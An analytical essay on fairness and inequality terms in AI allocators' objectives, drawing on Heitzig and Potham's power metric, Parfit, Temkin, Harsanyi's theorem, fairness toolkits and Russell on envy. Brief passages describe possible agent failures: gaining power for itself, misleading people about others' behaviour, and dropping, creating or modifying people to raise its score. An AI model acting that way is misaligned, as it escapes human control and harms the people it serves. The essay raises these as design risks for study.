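Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a much more general objective. Their AI agent would try to increase people's power to attain goals, and would care about how evenly people share it. With the settings they use, the agent calculates its score in three steps:

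1. For each goal a person might have, it estimates the probability that the person would attain it, allowing for human error and for how other people are likely to behave.
2. It squares these probabilities and adds them up. The result, X, is roughly the number of goals within the person's reach. Squaring favours reliable options, so a choice between two certain outcomes gives an X of 2, but a choice between two coin tosses with four different outcomes gives only 1.
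3. It adds up 1/X over all people, raises the total to the power of 1.1 and puts a minus sign in front.

The third step penalizes inequality. Going from one attainable goal to two reduces a person's 1/X from 1 to 0.5, while going from eight to nine reduces it by only about 0.014. Before the power of 1.1 is applied, this is Atkinson's formula with an ε of 2, using numbers of goals. It therefore passes both tests. The agent has no reason to take options away from a powerful person unless somebody else gains from it.

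The general version replaces the implicit exponent of 1 with a parameter ξ, so each person contributes 1/X^ξ. Heitzig and Potham chose a ξ of 1 because it protects a person's last real choice. Taking somebody from two attainable goals to one adds 0.5 to the total. Giving unlimited power to another person who also has two goals subtracts less than 0.5, so nothing the agent does for that one person can make up for the loss.

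Two beneficiaries are enough to reverse this. If two other people each go from two goals to five, the total falls by 0.6, which outweighs the first person's loss. Heitzig and Potham (2026) prove more generally that gains by k others, who also start with two goals, can never compensate for that loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one person against the combined gains of 1,000 others would therefore take a ξ of about 10, and against 8 billion others about 33. They concede that this much inequality aversion may seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to the idea of minimal individual rights.

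They use power instead of utility partly because people's preferences change and an observer can't reliably work them out from behaviour, so a system that maximises estimated utility may pursue the wrong thing. Power depends more on the structure of the situation, such as which doors are locked. It also makes comparisons between people easier. The probability of attaining a goal is always between 0 and 1, so nobody can dominate the calculation by having extremely intense preferences, as a "utility monster" would.

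Despite this advantage, the formula treats all of a person's possible goals alike, so being able to pick any of eight ice cream flavours counts as more power than being able to decide whether to have an operation. People also want some things, such as company or freedom from pain, for their own sake and not to keep their options open. Somebody also has to decide how finely to divide the world into goals. If the model distinguishes 50 brands of soap, a person with access to a supermarket will look very powerful. Heitzig and Potham recognise that a badly chosen set of goals could lead to wishful thinking, and in the 2026 paper they suggest, as a compromise, that the system give more weight to goals that, by its estimate, people actually have.

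The evidence so far is thin. In a 2025 experiment, a simulated robot shared a small grid with one human who was stuck behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way, without knowing where the human wanted to go. Because there was only one human, the experiment could not test whether the robot distributes power fairly. There is only theoretical analysis of that question. If power in bits (the logarithm of X) rises in proportion to resources, the robot would split resources equally between two people. It would concentrate them only if extra resources became much more valuable to somebody who already had many.

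The sum also covers only humans, so if the AI agent's power grows faster than people's, the widening gap doesn't lower the score. Heitzig and Potham expect that their agent might sometimes gain power in this way, or mislead people about each other's behaviour when this would help those people attain more goals.

### What a designer has to choose

Choosing a formula that passes both tests still leaves the designer with four decisions.

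The quantity has a starting point as well as a unit, and the Nash product's ranking can depend on that starting point. Suppose the payoffs in the running example are this month's earnings, and each person already has savings of 10. The Nash product ranks C above A on earnings alone, by 380 to 360, but A above C on earnings plus savings, by 40 × 22 = 880 to 30 × 29 = 870, even though the people and the options are the same. The plain sum and the Gini and variance penalties avoid this problem, because adding the same amount to everybody does not change their rankings of A, B and C.

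Whether an arrangement looks fair can depend on the time span measured. Suppose two people each have two attainable goals in one period and four in the other. Heitzig and Potham's agent would rather have them take turns, so that one has four goals while the other has two, than give both of them two goals first and four later. The sum of 1/X over both people and both periods is 1.5 under either plan, but the agent raises each period's sum to the power of 1.1, which favours the plan with the steadier sum. An auditor who measured the gap between the two people within each period would find that the agent had chosen the unequal plan.

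The designer must also fix the population, or the system may improve its score by changing who is in it. A delivery platform with the two people in A could drop the poorer one. The mean would rise from 21 to 30, the lowest payoff from 12 to 30, and the Gini coefficient would fall to 0. Under Heitzig and Potham's formula, each newcomer lowers the score, however well off they are, because every person adds a positive 1/X to the total. Heitzig and Potham warn that large-scale use would raise questions of population ethics and of who counts as human.

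To choose the weight, it helps to ask how much waste the allocator should accept. Suppose it takes 10 units from the first person in A and some are lost on the way. Each rule implies a minimum amount that must reach the second person for the transfer to be worthwhile.

| Rule | Smallest amount that must arrive |
|---|---|
| Sum | 10 |
| Atkinson, ε = 0.5 | 8.0 |
| Nash product | 6 |
| Gini penalty, λ = 1 | 3.3 |
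| Atkinson, ε = 2 | 3 |
| Maximin | anything above 0 |

People with no opinion about ε may well have one about this question. But the designer should ask it at more than one starting point, because rules that give similar answers for a large gap can differ over a small one. In C, where the two people have 20 and 19, the Gini penalty with a λ of 1 still gives a unit for the poorer person three times the weight of a unit for the richer. An allocator using it would take 0.6 from the richer person even if only 0.3 reached the poorer. An allocator using Atkinson's formula with an ε of 2 would not, because the formula gives the poorer person's unit only about 11 per cent more weight.

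## Whether equality should be valued for itself

A designer needs a reason to let an allocator waste anything to reduce inequality. Equality may lead to other good things, or it may be good in itself.

### Equality as a means

Inequality can have many bad effects. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1991), in *Equality or Priority?*, mentions conflict, envy, damaged self-respect and the power it gives some people over others. An unequal distribution of money also tends to lower total welfare, because an extra unit usually does more for somebody who has little. If the numbers in the running example are money, and welfare rises with the logarithm of money, total welfare is higher in C (20 and 19) than in A (30 and 12), at 5.94 against 5.89. An allocator that maximized only total welfare would therefore make the transfer.

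None of this requires an inequality penalty if the objective already covers the effects. Suppose the second person in A will cooperate less because of the gap. If the allocator can predict this, its forecast of later outcomes already includes the loss, and a penalty would count it twice. A penalty can still stand in for effects that the allocator cannot predict, but then its weight is an estimate that evidence could prove wrong. Such a penalty would justify moving to B (12 and 12) only if the effects of the gap would do more harm than losing the 18 units that the move destroys.

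Other people think a gap is bad even if it has no such effects. Parfit calls them telic egalitarians, and he tests their view with a world whose two halves don't know about each other, perhaps because nobody has crossed the Atlantic yet. Either half the people are at 100 and half at 200, or everybody is at 140. These are units of well-being, each worth the same to whoever gets it, so they already account for diminishing returns to money. The unequal world has the higher average, and its gap causes no envy or domination. Somebody who still prefers 140 for everybody must have a reason other than the effects of inequality.

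Deontic egalitarians, in Parfit's terms, care about equality only as a matter of how we ought to treat people. Suppose we are about to hand out equal shares when a gust of wind scatters the goods unevenly. A telic egalitarian, who values equality for itself, has a reason to redistribute them, but a deontic egalitarian may have none because nobody has treated anybody unfairly. For an AI system that allocates goods, the telic view suggests a term that scores outcomes, while the deontic view suggests a rule about how the system distributes them. Such a rule need not require the system to correct inequalities it did not create.

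### The levelling-down objection

Parfit's levelling-down objection is aimed at the telic view. Applied to A and B, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose it is bad in itself that some people are worse off than others.
2. Then removing an inequality makes things better in at least one respect, however it happens.
3. Going from A to B removes the inequality. The first person loses 18 and the second gains nothing.
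4. So B is better than A in one respect.
5. But a change that harms somebody and benefits nobody is not better in any respect.
6. So inequality is not bad in itself.

Parfit gives a harsher example, in which we make the sighted blind without helping anyone who is already blind. He objects that egalitarians have to find something good in this. He does not claim that they would recommend it, since nearly all of them also care about how well off people are.

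He does not raise this objection to transfers. If everybody were born as one of two twins, one sighted and one blind, he is inclined to think that a policy of transplanting one eye from each sighted twin to the other would be justified. Somebody gains from this policy, as in the move from A to C.

Deontic egalitarians avoid the objection by rejecting the first step. They can hold that we have reason to close a gap only when doing so benefits the worse off.

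### Whether an outcome can be worse if it is worse for nobody

In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin accepts that B is better in one respect but rejects the fifth step. He thinks the step is appealing because of a general principle he calls the Slogan, according to which one situation cannot be worse than another in any respect if it is worse for no one. He offers two main counterexamples to the Slogan.

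In the first, a generation can have children now and use up its resources, or wait a few years and conserve them. The children born later would be different people with better lives. Waiting would not have been better for the children born now, because they would never have existed. Their parents also do better by not waiting. So having children now is worse for nobody, but most people think it is the worse policy. A defender of the Slogan could limit it to choices that don't affect who exists.

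The second counterexample avoids that reply. Temkin imagines an afterlife in which the most evil mass murderers fare better than the saints, and thinks this is unjust even if it is worse for nobody. The philosopher John Broome answers that injustice is bad for the saints who suffer it. Temkin then removes the saints, leaving only murderers who live far better than they deserve. If that is bad, it cannot be because it is bad for the murderers. Broome thinks it isn't unjust, because he holds that desert determines only how people should fare relative to each other.

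Temkin's examples are a serious problem for the Slogan, at least for people who believe in desert. But the levelling-down objection doesn't need such a general principle. Somebody can think it bad that murderers live in bliss and still see nothing good in destroying the first person's 18 units. Parfit likewise thinks that the general principle has less force than the objection and cannot strengthen it. Temkin replies that an insistent denial is not an argument, and asks whether it isn't unfair that some people are blind through no fault of their own. They disagree about whether that unfairness gives us any reason to prefer a world where everybody is blind. Temkin says it does, but that other considerations easily outweigh this reason.

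### Better in one respect but worse overall

Most egalitarians are pluralists who value both equality and benefits to people, so they can say that one outcome is better than another in one respect but worse overall. Parfit calls them moderates if they think extra benefits always outweigh the added inequality when nobody loses. He calls them strong egalitarians if they think the added inequality sometimes makes the outcome worse overall even when nobody loses.

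The moderate view may seem trivial, as if equality never made a difference. Parfit shows that it can, using three outcomes:

| | Half the people | The other half | Total − weight × gap, with one person in each half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Unequal, nobody loses | 100 | 200 | 300 − 100 × weight |
| Unequal, some lose | 70 | 200 | 270 − 130 × weight |

A moderate can rank the second outcome first and the third last. Under the simple penalty in the last column, any weight between about 0.54 and 1 gives that ranking. An allocator with such a weight gives up 70 units to avoid the third outcome, but it never levels down.

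This doesn't fully answer the objection, because moderates still have to accept the fourth step. Some of them reply that we should judge a moral theory only by what it implies overall. Parfit (2012) disagrees, because a theory can also make implausible claims about which facts make outcomes better or worse.

A term that rewards B's equality can become dangerous when the system measures something else badly. The question therefore matters to designers, even though an allocator acts only on its overall score. When the term's weight is 0.8, the system chooses A, which scores 27.6 to B's 24. If it counts only half of what the surplus is worth to the first person but still penalises the whole gap, A scores only 18.6, and the system chooses B, destroying the surplus.

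### Giving priority to the worse off

Parfit's alternative is the Priority View, or prioritarianism, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. He compares this to the way people high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, but not because others are lower down. Similarly, a benefit to somebody at 12 matters more than an equal benefit to somebody at 30, and it would matter just as much if the person at 30 did not exist.

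Prioritarianism uses a concave sum like Atkinson's, applied to well-being. No term in the sum is higher in B than in A, so a prioritarian can deny that B is better in any respect. Prioritarians can also prefer the world where everybody is at 140, if they give enough priority to the worse off. Atkinson's formula ranks that world higher when ε is 2, but ranks the unequal world slightly higher when ε is 1.

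A gap penalty makes the value of a benefit depend on what others have. If the score is the total minus half the gap, giving one unit to somebody at 12 adds 1.5 when the other person is at 30, but only 0.5 when the other person is at 5. A prioritarian score rises by the same amount in both cases, so an allocator using it can decide between two users without knowing how everybody else is doing.

Temkin considers prioritarianism plausible but denies that it is a form of egalitarianism, because it favours an enormous increase in inequality if that is the only way to help the worst-off slightly. Following Ingmar Persson, he also argues that prioritarians themselves reject the spirit of the Slogan. They think that giving a unit to the person at 12 improves the world more than giving it to the person at 30, although each would gain the same amount, so the additional improvement is not good for anybody.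 That is a fair point against prioritarians who rely on the Slogan, but on their view, a change that benefits nobody still never has value.

In 2009 the philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve raised a different problem, about choices that affect only one person. Suppose a patient can have a treatment that leaves her well-being at 30 or 12 with equal probability, or one that leaves it at 20 for certain. If it is reasonable for her to maximise her expected well-being, she should take the first, which has an expected value of 21. But a prioritarian who averages the logarithms of the possible outcomes would choose the second for her, because by that measure the gamble is only as good as a certain well-being of about 19. This seems wrong, because the choice involves nobody else who could be worse off than she is.

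Prioritarians can avoid this by basing priority on people's expected well-being. They would then choose the first treatment. But they would also rather toss a coin to decide which of two people gets 30 and which gets 12 than give both of them 20, although they know that somebody will end up with 12.

The view also does not determine how much priority to give to the worse off. Parfit says we must simply use our judgement, and the same is true of pluralists who weigh equality against total benefit.

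### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to leave no room for a separate concern with equality. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) presents a version of the theorem that rests on two assumptions.

The first is that each person's good and the overall good both follow expected utility theory. This theory assigns a utility to every outcome and ranks uncertain prospects by their average utility, weighted by probability. It rests on four axioms about any prospects X, Y and Z:

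- Completeness: either X or Y is better, or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if X is no worse than Y, and Y is no worse than Z, then X is no worse than Z.
- Independence: mixing the same chance of Z into both X and Y doesn't change which of them is better.
- Continuity: if Y lies between X and Z in value, some mixtures of X and Z are better than Y and others are worse.

The second assumption, Ex-Ante Pareto, is that one prospect is at least as good overall as another if it is at least as good for everybody, and better overall if it is also better for somebody.

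The theorem concludes that the overall good is a weighted sum of people's utilities. To see why, suppose Ann and Bob each have a utility scale from 0 (their worst outcome) to 1 (their best). Let V(a, b) be the overall value when Ann has a and Bob has b, with V(0, 0) set to 0. Now compare two lotteries that depend on a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First lottery | Ann a, Bob b | Ann 0, Bob 0 |
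| Second lottery | Ann a, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob b |

Both lotteries give Ann a half chance of a, and both give Bob a half chance of b. They are equally good for each of them, so by Ex-Ante Pareto they are equally good overall. Expected utility theory then gives

½V(a, b) + ½V(0, 0) = ½V(a, 0) + ½V(0, b), so V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b)

For Ann, an outcome with a utility of a is exactly as good as a probability a of her best outcome and otherwise her worst. If Bob stays at 0 throughout, only Ann's good is at stake, so V(a, 0) = a × V(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to Bob, which gives

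V(a, b) = a × V(1, 0) + b × V(0, 1)

The two constants are the weights. If we can compare people's well-being, and it makes no difference who has which level, we can measure everybody's utility on one scale and weight it equally. *Harsanyi, John C. (1920–2000)* (Weymark 2013) describes Harsanyi's original version, in which the second assumption required only that society be indifferent whenever everybody is. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that this version allows negative weights.

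An egalitarian should object to the first step. Let a and b both be 1. In the first lottery, Ann and Bob either both get their best outcome or both get their worst. In the second, one of them always gets the best and the other the worst. Anyone who values equality for itself has a reason to prefer the first lottery, but Ex-Ante Pareto requires indifference. The theorem therefore shows that egalitarians have to reject Ex-Ante Pareto, which they may well be willing to do.

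### The argument against equality terms in AI

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the theorem to "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), a proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. This requires combining many people's preferences. The post assumes that the people and the AI all follow expected utility theory, and that there are at least two options that everybody ranks the same way. It concludes that unless the AI maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities, it may choose an option over one that everybody prefers. It asks readers who want an extra term for equality whether the term is worth that risk.

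Suppose the numbers in the running example are utilities, and an AI can either give two people 20 each or toss a coin to decide who gets 30 and who gets 12. Both people prefer the toss, which gives each of them 21 on average. If the AI maximises the expected total minus half the gap, the toss scores 42 − 9 = 33 and the equal split scores 40, so the AI chooses the split against both people's wishes.

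This is a real drawback, but "worse for everybody" describes only what people expect before the toss. Afterwards, one of them will have 12 instead of 20, which the AI can predict with certainty. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention several philosophers who accept the Pareto principle for certain outcomes and reject it for uncertain prospects. A concave sum satisfies the principle for certain outcomes, but a large enough gap penalty violates it. At a weight of 2, the penalty ranks 11 for each person above A.

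The argument becomes stronger if the AI makes many such decisions. If it refuses 1,000 independent tosses, each person ends up with 20,000. If it accepts them, each almost certainly ends up with more, about 21,000 on average. Applying the penalty to each decision would therefore make both people worse off in fact as well as in expectation. A penalty on the final totals would not, because the gap between the totals would average only about 450, far too little to outweigh the combined gain of 2,000 units.

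The theorem also doesn't fix the weight each person's utility gets, so an AI that counted Ann's utility a thousand times as much as Bob's would satisfy the axioms. The post assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences, and says that without this assumption an AI might have an incentive to create, destroy or modify people to make the sum easier to increase. The utilities also include any envy that people feel, although Harsanyi wanted to exclude antisocial preferences.

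### Tossing a coin for one good

The economist Peter Diamond raised an objection to Harsanyi in 1967. Suppose there is one indivisible good, worth 10 to whichever of Ann or Bob gets it. With equal weights, the sum is 10 whether we give it to Ann, give it to Bob or toss a coin. But tossing a coin seems better, because it gives both of them a chance. If the good is worth 10.1 to Ann, giving it to her yields 10.1, while a coin toss yields 10.05 on average. Maximising the sum would then never give Bob a chance, however often the choice came up.

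An ordinary inequality penalty doesn't solve this. In each case one person ends up with everything, so at a weight of 0.5 all three options score 5. The allocator favours the toss only if it applies the penalty to the amount each person can expect. Ann and Bob then expect 5 each, so there is no gap and the toss scores 10. A welfare function of expected returns, like the one in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, can have this effect.

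Such an allocator violates independence, because it ranks a mixture of two equally good options above both of them. After the coin has landed in Ann's favour, giving her the good has a score of 5 and tossing again has a score of 10, so a system that recalculates from scratch would keep tossing and never give the good to anyone. To avoid this, it has to take into account that Bob has already had his chance.

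A commenter on the LessWrong post describes a similar problem in bargaining. One agent wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants staples, and each has a 30 per cent chance of winning if they fight. An AI that picks paperclips or staples makes one of them worse off than fighting would, while a 50–50 lottery improves both agents' chances. But an AI that follows expected utility theory can't prefer the lottery to both certain outcomes. Other commenters discuss letting a coin toss determine the AI's objective before it starts.

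Defenders of Harsanyi can reply that losing a fair toss and being passed over are different outcomes for Bob. If being passed over is bad for him, his utility already reflects this, and the sum of utilities can favour the toss. If it is unfair but not bad for anyone, preferring the toss for that reason violates Ex-Ante Pareto. The disagreement is then the one between Temkin and his opponents over whether something can be worse without being worse for anyone.

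### What the utilities measure

Under the theorem, we should add up utilities, but these represent how good different prospects are for a person and need not measure well-being. Amartya Sen made this objection in 1976, and Weymark later formalised it.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a utility equal to the square root of well-being to illustrate the problem. If two people have a well-being of 5 each, their utilities add up to 4.47. If one has 10 and the other has 0, the sum is only 3.16, although total well-being is the same. So the theorem is compatible with prioritarianism.

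But the theorem links attitudes to inequality with attitudes to risk. With the same square root, a certain 5 is also better for one person than a coin toss between 10 and 0, so a prioritarian who accepts the theorem has to say that the patient with two treatments should be cautious for her own sake. The AI that refused the coin toss was more averse to inequality between people than to risk within one life, which the theorem rules out.

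To get from the theorem to ordinary utilitarianism, we also have to assume that one prospect is better for somebody than another exactly when it gives them higher expected well-being. This implies that a bet with an even chance of doubling or losing all their well-being is just as good for them as not betting, which Broome considers implausible at first sight.

Alternatively, well-being may have no natural scale. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use an analogy from the philosopher Hilary Greaves. We can tell which of two boxes is bigger by checking which fits through a door, but "twice the size" could mean twice the side length or twice the volume. If well-being is like this, we could define its units by the risks that are worth taking. Utility and well-being would then coincide, and prioritarians would need some other measure to state their view.

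Well-being can also be measured by comparing lengths of time. If four years in some state are as good as one year in a good state, the first state gets a value of ¼. But this assumes that every year counts equally. A designer who tells a system to maximise the sum of the logarithms of well-being is therefore choosing both the logarithm and a way to measure well-being, and how much priority the system gives to the worse off depends on both.

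### Levelling down in machine-learning classifiers

Some machine-learning systems level down even though nobody decided they should. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) examines methods that make a classifier treat groups equally by some measure. One common measure is recall, the share of true cases that the classifier finds.

They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer with lower recall for Black patients than for white patients. Suppose it finds 70 of every 100 future cancers among Black patients and 90 among white patients. Developers can find more cancers among Black patients by relabelling some whose risk is uncertain as high risk, but this also causes more false alarms. Say they can reach 80 before the false alarms become unacceptable. To equalise recall, they then have to lower the figure for white patients to 80 by relabelling some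 of them as low risk. The system then misses 10 more of every 100 cancers among white patients without finding any more among Black patients.

This happens because the fairness measure doesn't specify a level. Recall is equal if the system finds every cancer in both groups, and also if it finds none. Developers usually choose the most accurate classifier that satisfies the measure, and changing the least confident predictions reduces accuracy the least. Raising the worse-served group a little and lowering the other therefore loses less accuracy than raising the worse-served group all the way, which would mean overriding more confident predictions. Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved in 2017 that helping the disadvantaged group and harming the advantaged one is the optimal strategy if the classifier's confidence scores are accurate for every group.

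Mittelstadt and colleagues tested this on example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In Fairlearn they separately enforced equal rates of positive decisions, equal recall and equal true negative rates. They also allowed larger decision trees so that the model could distinguish between the groups. Each time, the toolkit reached parity by improving the figure for one group and worsening it for the other. The IBM example showed the same pattern.

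Mittelstadt and colleagues define levelling down as a loss to one group that isn't needed for the other group's gain, and they admit that these tests can't show whether the losses were needed. If a clinic can scan only a fixed number of patients, fewer scans for one group may allow more for the other, which is a transfer, like going from A to C. In the imagined cancer system, the last step frees up scans but no Black patient gets one, so it is closer to going from A to B.

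In a computer vision study by Dominik Zietlow and colleagues (2022), most of the fairness methods reduced the gap in recall between groups while lowering average recall for every group. Developers can easily miss this, because fairness reports often give only the difference between groups. If recall fell from 90% for one group and 70% for another to 60% for both, it would look like an improvement because the gap shrank from 20 points to 0.

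Mittelstadt and colleagues call the result "strict egalitarianism by default", since the method treats parity as the only goal of fairness even if its developers would reject that view. They propose minimum rates instead, such as a recall of at least 80 per cent for every group. In the cancer example, this would leave recall at 90 per cent for white patients and raise it to 80 per cent for Black patients. The remaining 10-point gap may still be unjust, but lowering recall for white patients would only hide it. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest addressing it with better data and access to healthcare.

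## Whether an AI should count people's envy

A system designed only to satisfy people's preferences can also level down, even without an inequality penalty. If some of those people hate being behind, the system has a reason to hold others back. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists "anti-social preferences" among the known problems of building AI around human preferences, an approach it describes as dominant in theory and practice.

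### Adding up people's utilities

As we saw with the weights from experiments, an allocator that adds up two people's Fehr–Schmidt utilities prefers B (12 and 12) to A (30 and 12) once alpha and beta add up to more than 1. If the richer person has x and the poorer has y, the sum is

x + y − (α + β)(x − y) = (1 − α − β)x + (1 + α + β)y

Here α is the poorer person's envy weight and β is the richer person's guilt weight. An extra unit for the richer person counts as 1 − (α + β), so it counts as a loss when α + β is greater than 1, even though no one gave the allocator equality as a goal.

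| Average weights from | α + β | Value of the richer person's extra unit | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis | 0.80 | 0.20 | 27.6 | 24 | 38.2 |
| Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 calibration | 1.165 | −0.165 | 21.0 | 24 | 37.8 |

These scores come from putting the average weights into the formula; the economists didn't calculate them. C (20 and 19) still wins in both rows.

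The 1999 average is high because a tenth of that population has an alpha of 4. If we draw two people at random from it and put one of them ahead, their own weights favour A in 48 per cent of cases, B in 43 per cent, and neither in the rest. An allocator that used only the averages would choose B for every pair.

The threshold of 1 also holds for the richest person in a larger group. If everybody has the same weights, the sum for n people is

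total × (1 − (α + β) × G × n/(n − 1))

where G is the Gini coefficient. When α + β is 1, this is exactly the "equality times productivity" that the planner in *The AI Economist* maximised. The simulated workers had no envy or guilt in their utilities, but the planner ranked their incomes as if they had.

Adding up utilities also rewards people for being envious. Suppose three people have 30, 12 and 12. One of the poorer two has an alpha of 4, and nobody else minds inequality. The allocator has one unit to hand out. Giving it to the envious person raises the sum by 3, because they gain the unit and are less far behind the richest person. Giving it to the other poor person lowers the sum by 1, because the envious person's distress outweighs the gain. An allocator that maximizes the sum therefore ranks throwing the unit away above giving it to the other poor person, who has just as little but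 doesn't mind inequality.

### Russell on caring, envy and pride

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes machines whose only purpose is to satisfy human preferences. They start out uncertain about these preferences and learn about them mainly from people's behaviour. In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he lists open problems for this design, including the preferences of "evil individuals" and people's concern with relative position.

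His model has two people, Alice and Bob. Each has an intrinsic well-being, which covers things like shelter and safety that are desirable without reference to anybody else. Alice's utility is her own well-being plus a caring factor, C_AB, times Bob's well-being. Bob's utility is his own well-being plus C_BA times Alice's. A machine that adds the two utilities therefore maximises

(1 + C_BA) × Alice's well-being + (1 + C_AB) × Bob's well-being

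Suppose Alice is selfish, with a caring factor of 0, and Bob has a caring factor of 0.5. If well-being rises with the logarithm of resources, the machine gives Alice 60 per cent of them and Bob 40 per cent. Russell acknowledges that this may look grossly unfair to Bob, who gets less because he is nicer. But he argues that Bob would be content with the result and even resist a transfer from Alice.

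That doesn't follow if the machine maximises the sum. At the maximum, a tiny transfer that makes Alice worse off barely changes the sum, so it must make Bob better off by about the same amount. With these numbers, Bob would most like two-thirds of the resources, so he has a real complaint.

If Bob's caring factor were −0.5, the machine would give him those two-thirds. Russell calls a negative factor "negative altruism" and distinguishes it from greed. A greedy person will reduce someone else's share to enlarge their own, but a negative altruist is pleased by the other person's loss even if they gain nothing else from it. If Bob's factor were below −1, the machine's objective would favor harming Alice even when that freed no resources for him. Russell thinks designers may reasonably put a "(cautious) thumb on the scales" against such preferences.

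Russell believes that people put a negative weight on others' well-being less often out of sadism than out of envy and pride. Envy makes Bob unhappier the further Alice is ahead of him, and pride makes Alice happier the further she is ahead of Bob. In Fehr and Schmidt's terms, envy is a positive alpha and pride is a negative beta. Each puts a negative weight on the other person's well-being, so Russell says they work roughly like sadism. If E is the strength of Bob's envy and P is the strength of Alice's pride, the sum of their utilities is total well-being plus (P − E) times the gap, so equally strong envy and pride cancel out. If the pride is stronger, a machine maximizing this sum has a reason to widen the gap.

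Russell illustrates how strong these feelings can be with a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs, who met a farmer in Bangladesh after a major flood. The farmer had lost his house, his fields, his animals and one of his children, but said he was pretty happy because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children.

A more ordinary example is the positional good, the economist Fred Hirsch's 1977 term for something people value partly because others have less or worse. Suppose a car costs 5 and is useful only for status. If Alice buys one, she gains 8 units of pride and Bob suffers 8 units of envy. If Bob then buys one too, they have equal status again and each has lost 5. Two AI assistants that each served only one of them would recommend both purchases, while a machine that served both people would recommend neither. That machine has to understand status even if its designers think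 status is trivial.

Russell considers giving "little or no weight" to envy and pride but doesn't commit to it. He worries that they may be essential to self-esteem, and that ignoring such common feelings could have unforeseen consequences. A review on the blog TurnTrout summarises this part of his plan as "perhaps down-weighting motivations such as envy". The reviewer mainly worries that Russell's approach requires designers to get one component after another right; a filter for envy would add another.

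### Harsanyi's reason for leaving envy out

John Harsanyi, whose theorem makes the overall good a weighted sum of utilities, did not want that sum to include every preference. In a passage that Russell quotes, he argues that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt someone else. We may have a duty to help the second person in A get more than 12, but we have no duty to help them destroy the first person's 18.

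This objection is persuasive when satisfying envy means harming somebody, but it applies less clearly when a system hands out something new. If two people have an equal claim to a spare ticket, giving it to the one who would resent missing out doesn't obviously hurt the other. The better objection in that case is that the choice rewards resentment.

Harsanyi's argument does not depend on envy being bad for the envious. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he defines people's interests by their own informed preferences, those they would have if they knew the relevant facts and made full use of them. He says that replacing these with our values would be a "morally unacceptable imposition".

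Better information would remove some resentment. Somebody may resent a colleague because of a false rumour about their salary. Harsanyi mentions a person who feels hostile to a stranger only because the stranger's accent reminds them of a bad teacher they had at school years earlier. But a lot of envy is well informed. The second person in A may know exactly what the first person has and still hate that they have it.

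To deal with that, Harsanyi adds a second step. People's external preferences, roughly those about what others should get, may stay in their own utility functions, but the social utility function leaves them out. This removes guilt as well as envy. Suppose the first person in A has a beta of 0.7, which is enough guilt for them to prefer C, and the second person also prefers C. An allocator that ignores both people's external preferences compares only the totals, 42 for A and 39 for C, so it keeps A even though both people want C.

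Dropping only envy can also lead to a choice that nobody wants. Suppose two people each have an alpha of 0.5 and a beta of 0, and the allocator can either give them 20 each or toss a coin to decide who gets 30 and who gets 12. The toss is worth ½ × 30 + ½ × (12 − ½ × 18) = 16.5 to each person, so both prefer the equal split. If the allocator ignores their envy, it values the toss at 21 for each person and tosses the coin.

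### Ng on counting welfare more than once

In *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, Ng (1999) gives another reason to exclude some concern for others, even kind concern. In his example, the first person's utility is just their own welfare, by which Ng means happiness. The second person's utility is her own welfare plus half of the first person's.

| State | First person's welfare | Second person's welfare | Total welfare | Second person's utility | Total utility |
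|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| Y | 6 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 11 |

Total welfare is higher in X, but total utility is higher in Y because it counts the first person's welfare one and a half times. The second person prefers X, by 8 to 5. If society chooses by total utility, her kindness causes it to choose Y, the state she likes less.

Ng argues that a sum of everybody's welfare already gives full weight to the people Ann cares about, so the sum doesn't need to count them again through her. The same argument applies to ill will. If Ann wished Bob harm, including that wish in her utility would cancel part of the weight that the sum gives to his welfare, and he would count for less than one person.

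However, Ng doesn't exclude every effect that other people's lives have on us. He distinguishes "minding", which changes how happy a person is, from "concerning", which changes what they would choose without affecting how they feel. Minding should count. Suppose one of two people has to die, and only one of them has relatives who would grieve. Most of us would hope that the one with the relatives survives. This preference doesn't count anybody's welfare twice, because the grief is additional suffering.

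To show that pure concern exists, Ng imagines that the Devil makes you press one of two buttons. The first gives you 1,000 trillion units of happiness and sends everybody else to hell. The second gives you 999 trillion and everybody else a pleasant life. You will immediately forget the choice, so you can't feel guilty or proud afterwards. Most people would press the second button, although it leaves them slightly less happy.

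If we treat envy in the same way, we should ignore a mere wish that the neighbours had less but fully count misery at their success. This distinction matters a great deal in the running example. The next table uses the average weights from 1999, and B is worth 24 in every row.

| What the allocator counts | A | C | Choice | Choice if C is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs only | 42 | 39 | A | A |
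| Payoffs and guilt | 36.3 | 38.7 | C | A |
| Payoffs, guilt and half of the envy | 28.7 | 38.3 | C | A |
| Payoffs, guilt and all of the envy | 21.0 | 37.8 | C | B |

The result in the last row holds only if nearly all of the guilt and envy is felt. If 15 per cent of the combined weight reflected a preference with no feeling behind it, the remainder would be 0.99 and the allocator would keep A. Researchers usually infer the weights from people's choices, but Beranek and colleagues found that these are only loosely related to how people say they feel. So a designer who wants to follow Ng can't simply use an alpha from an ultimatum game.

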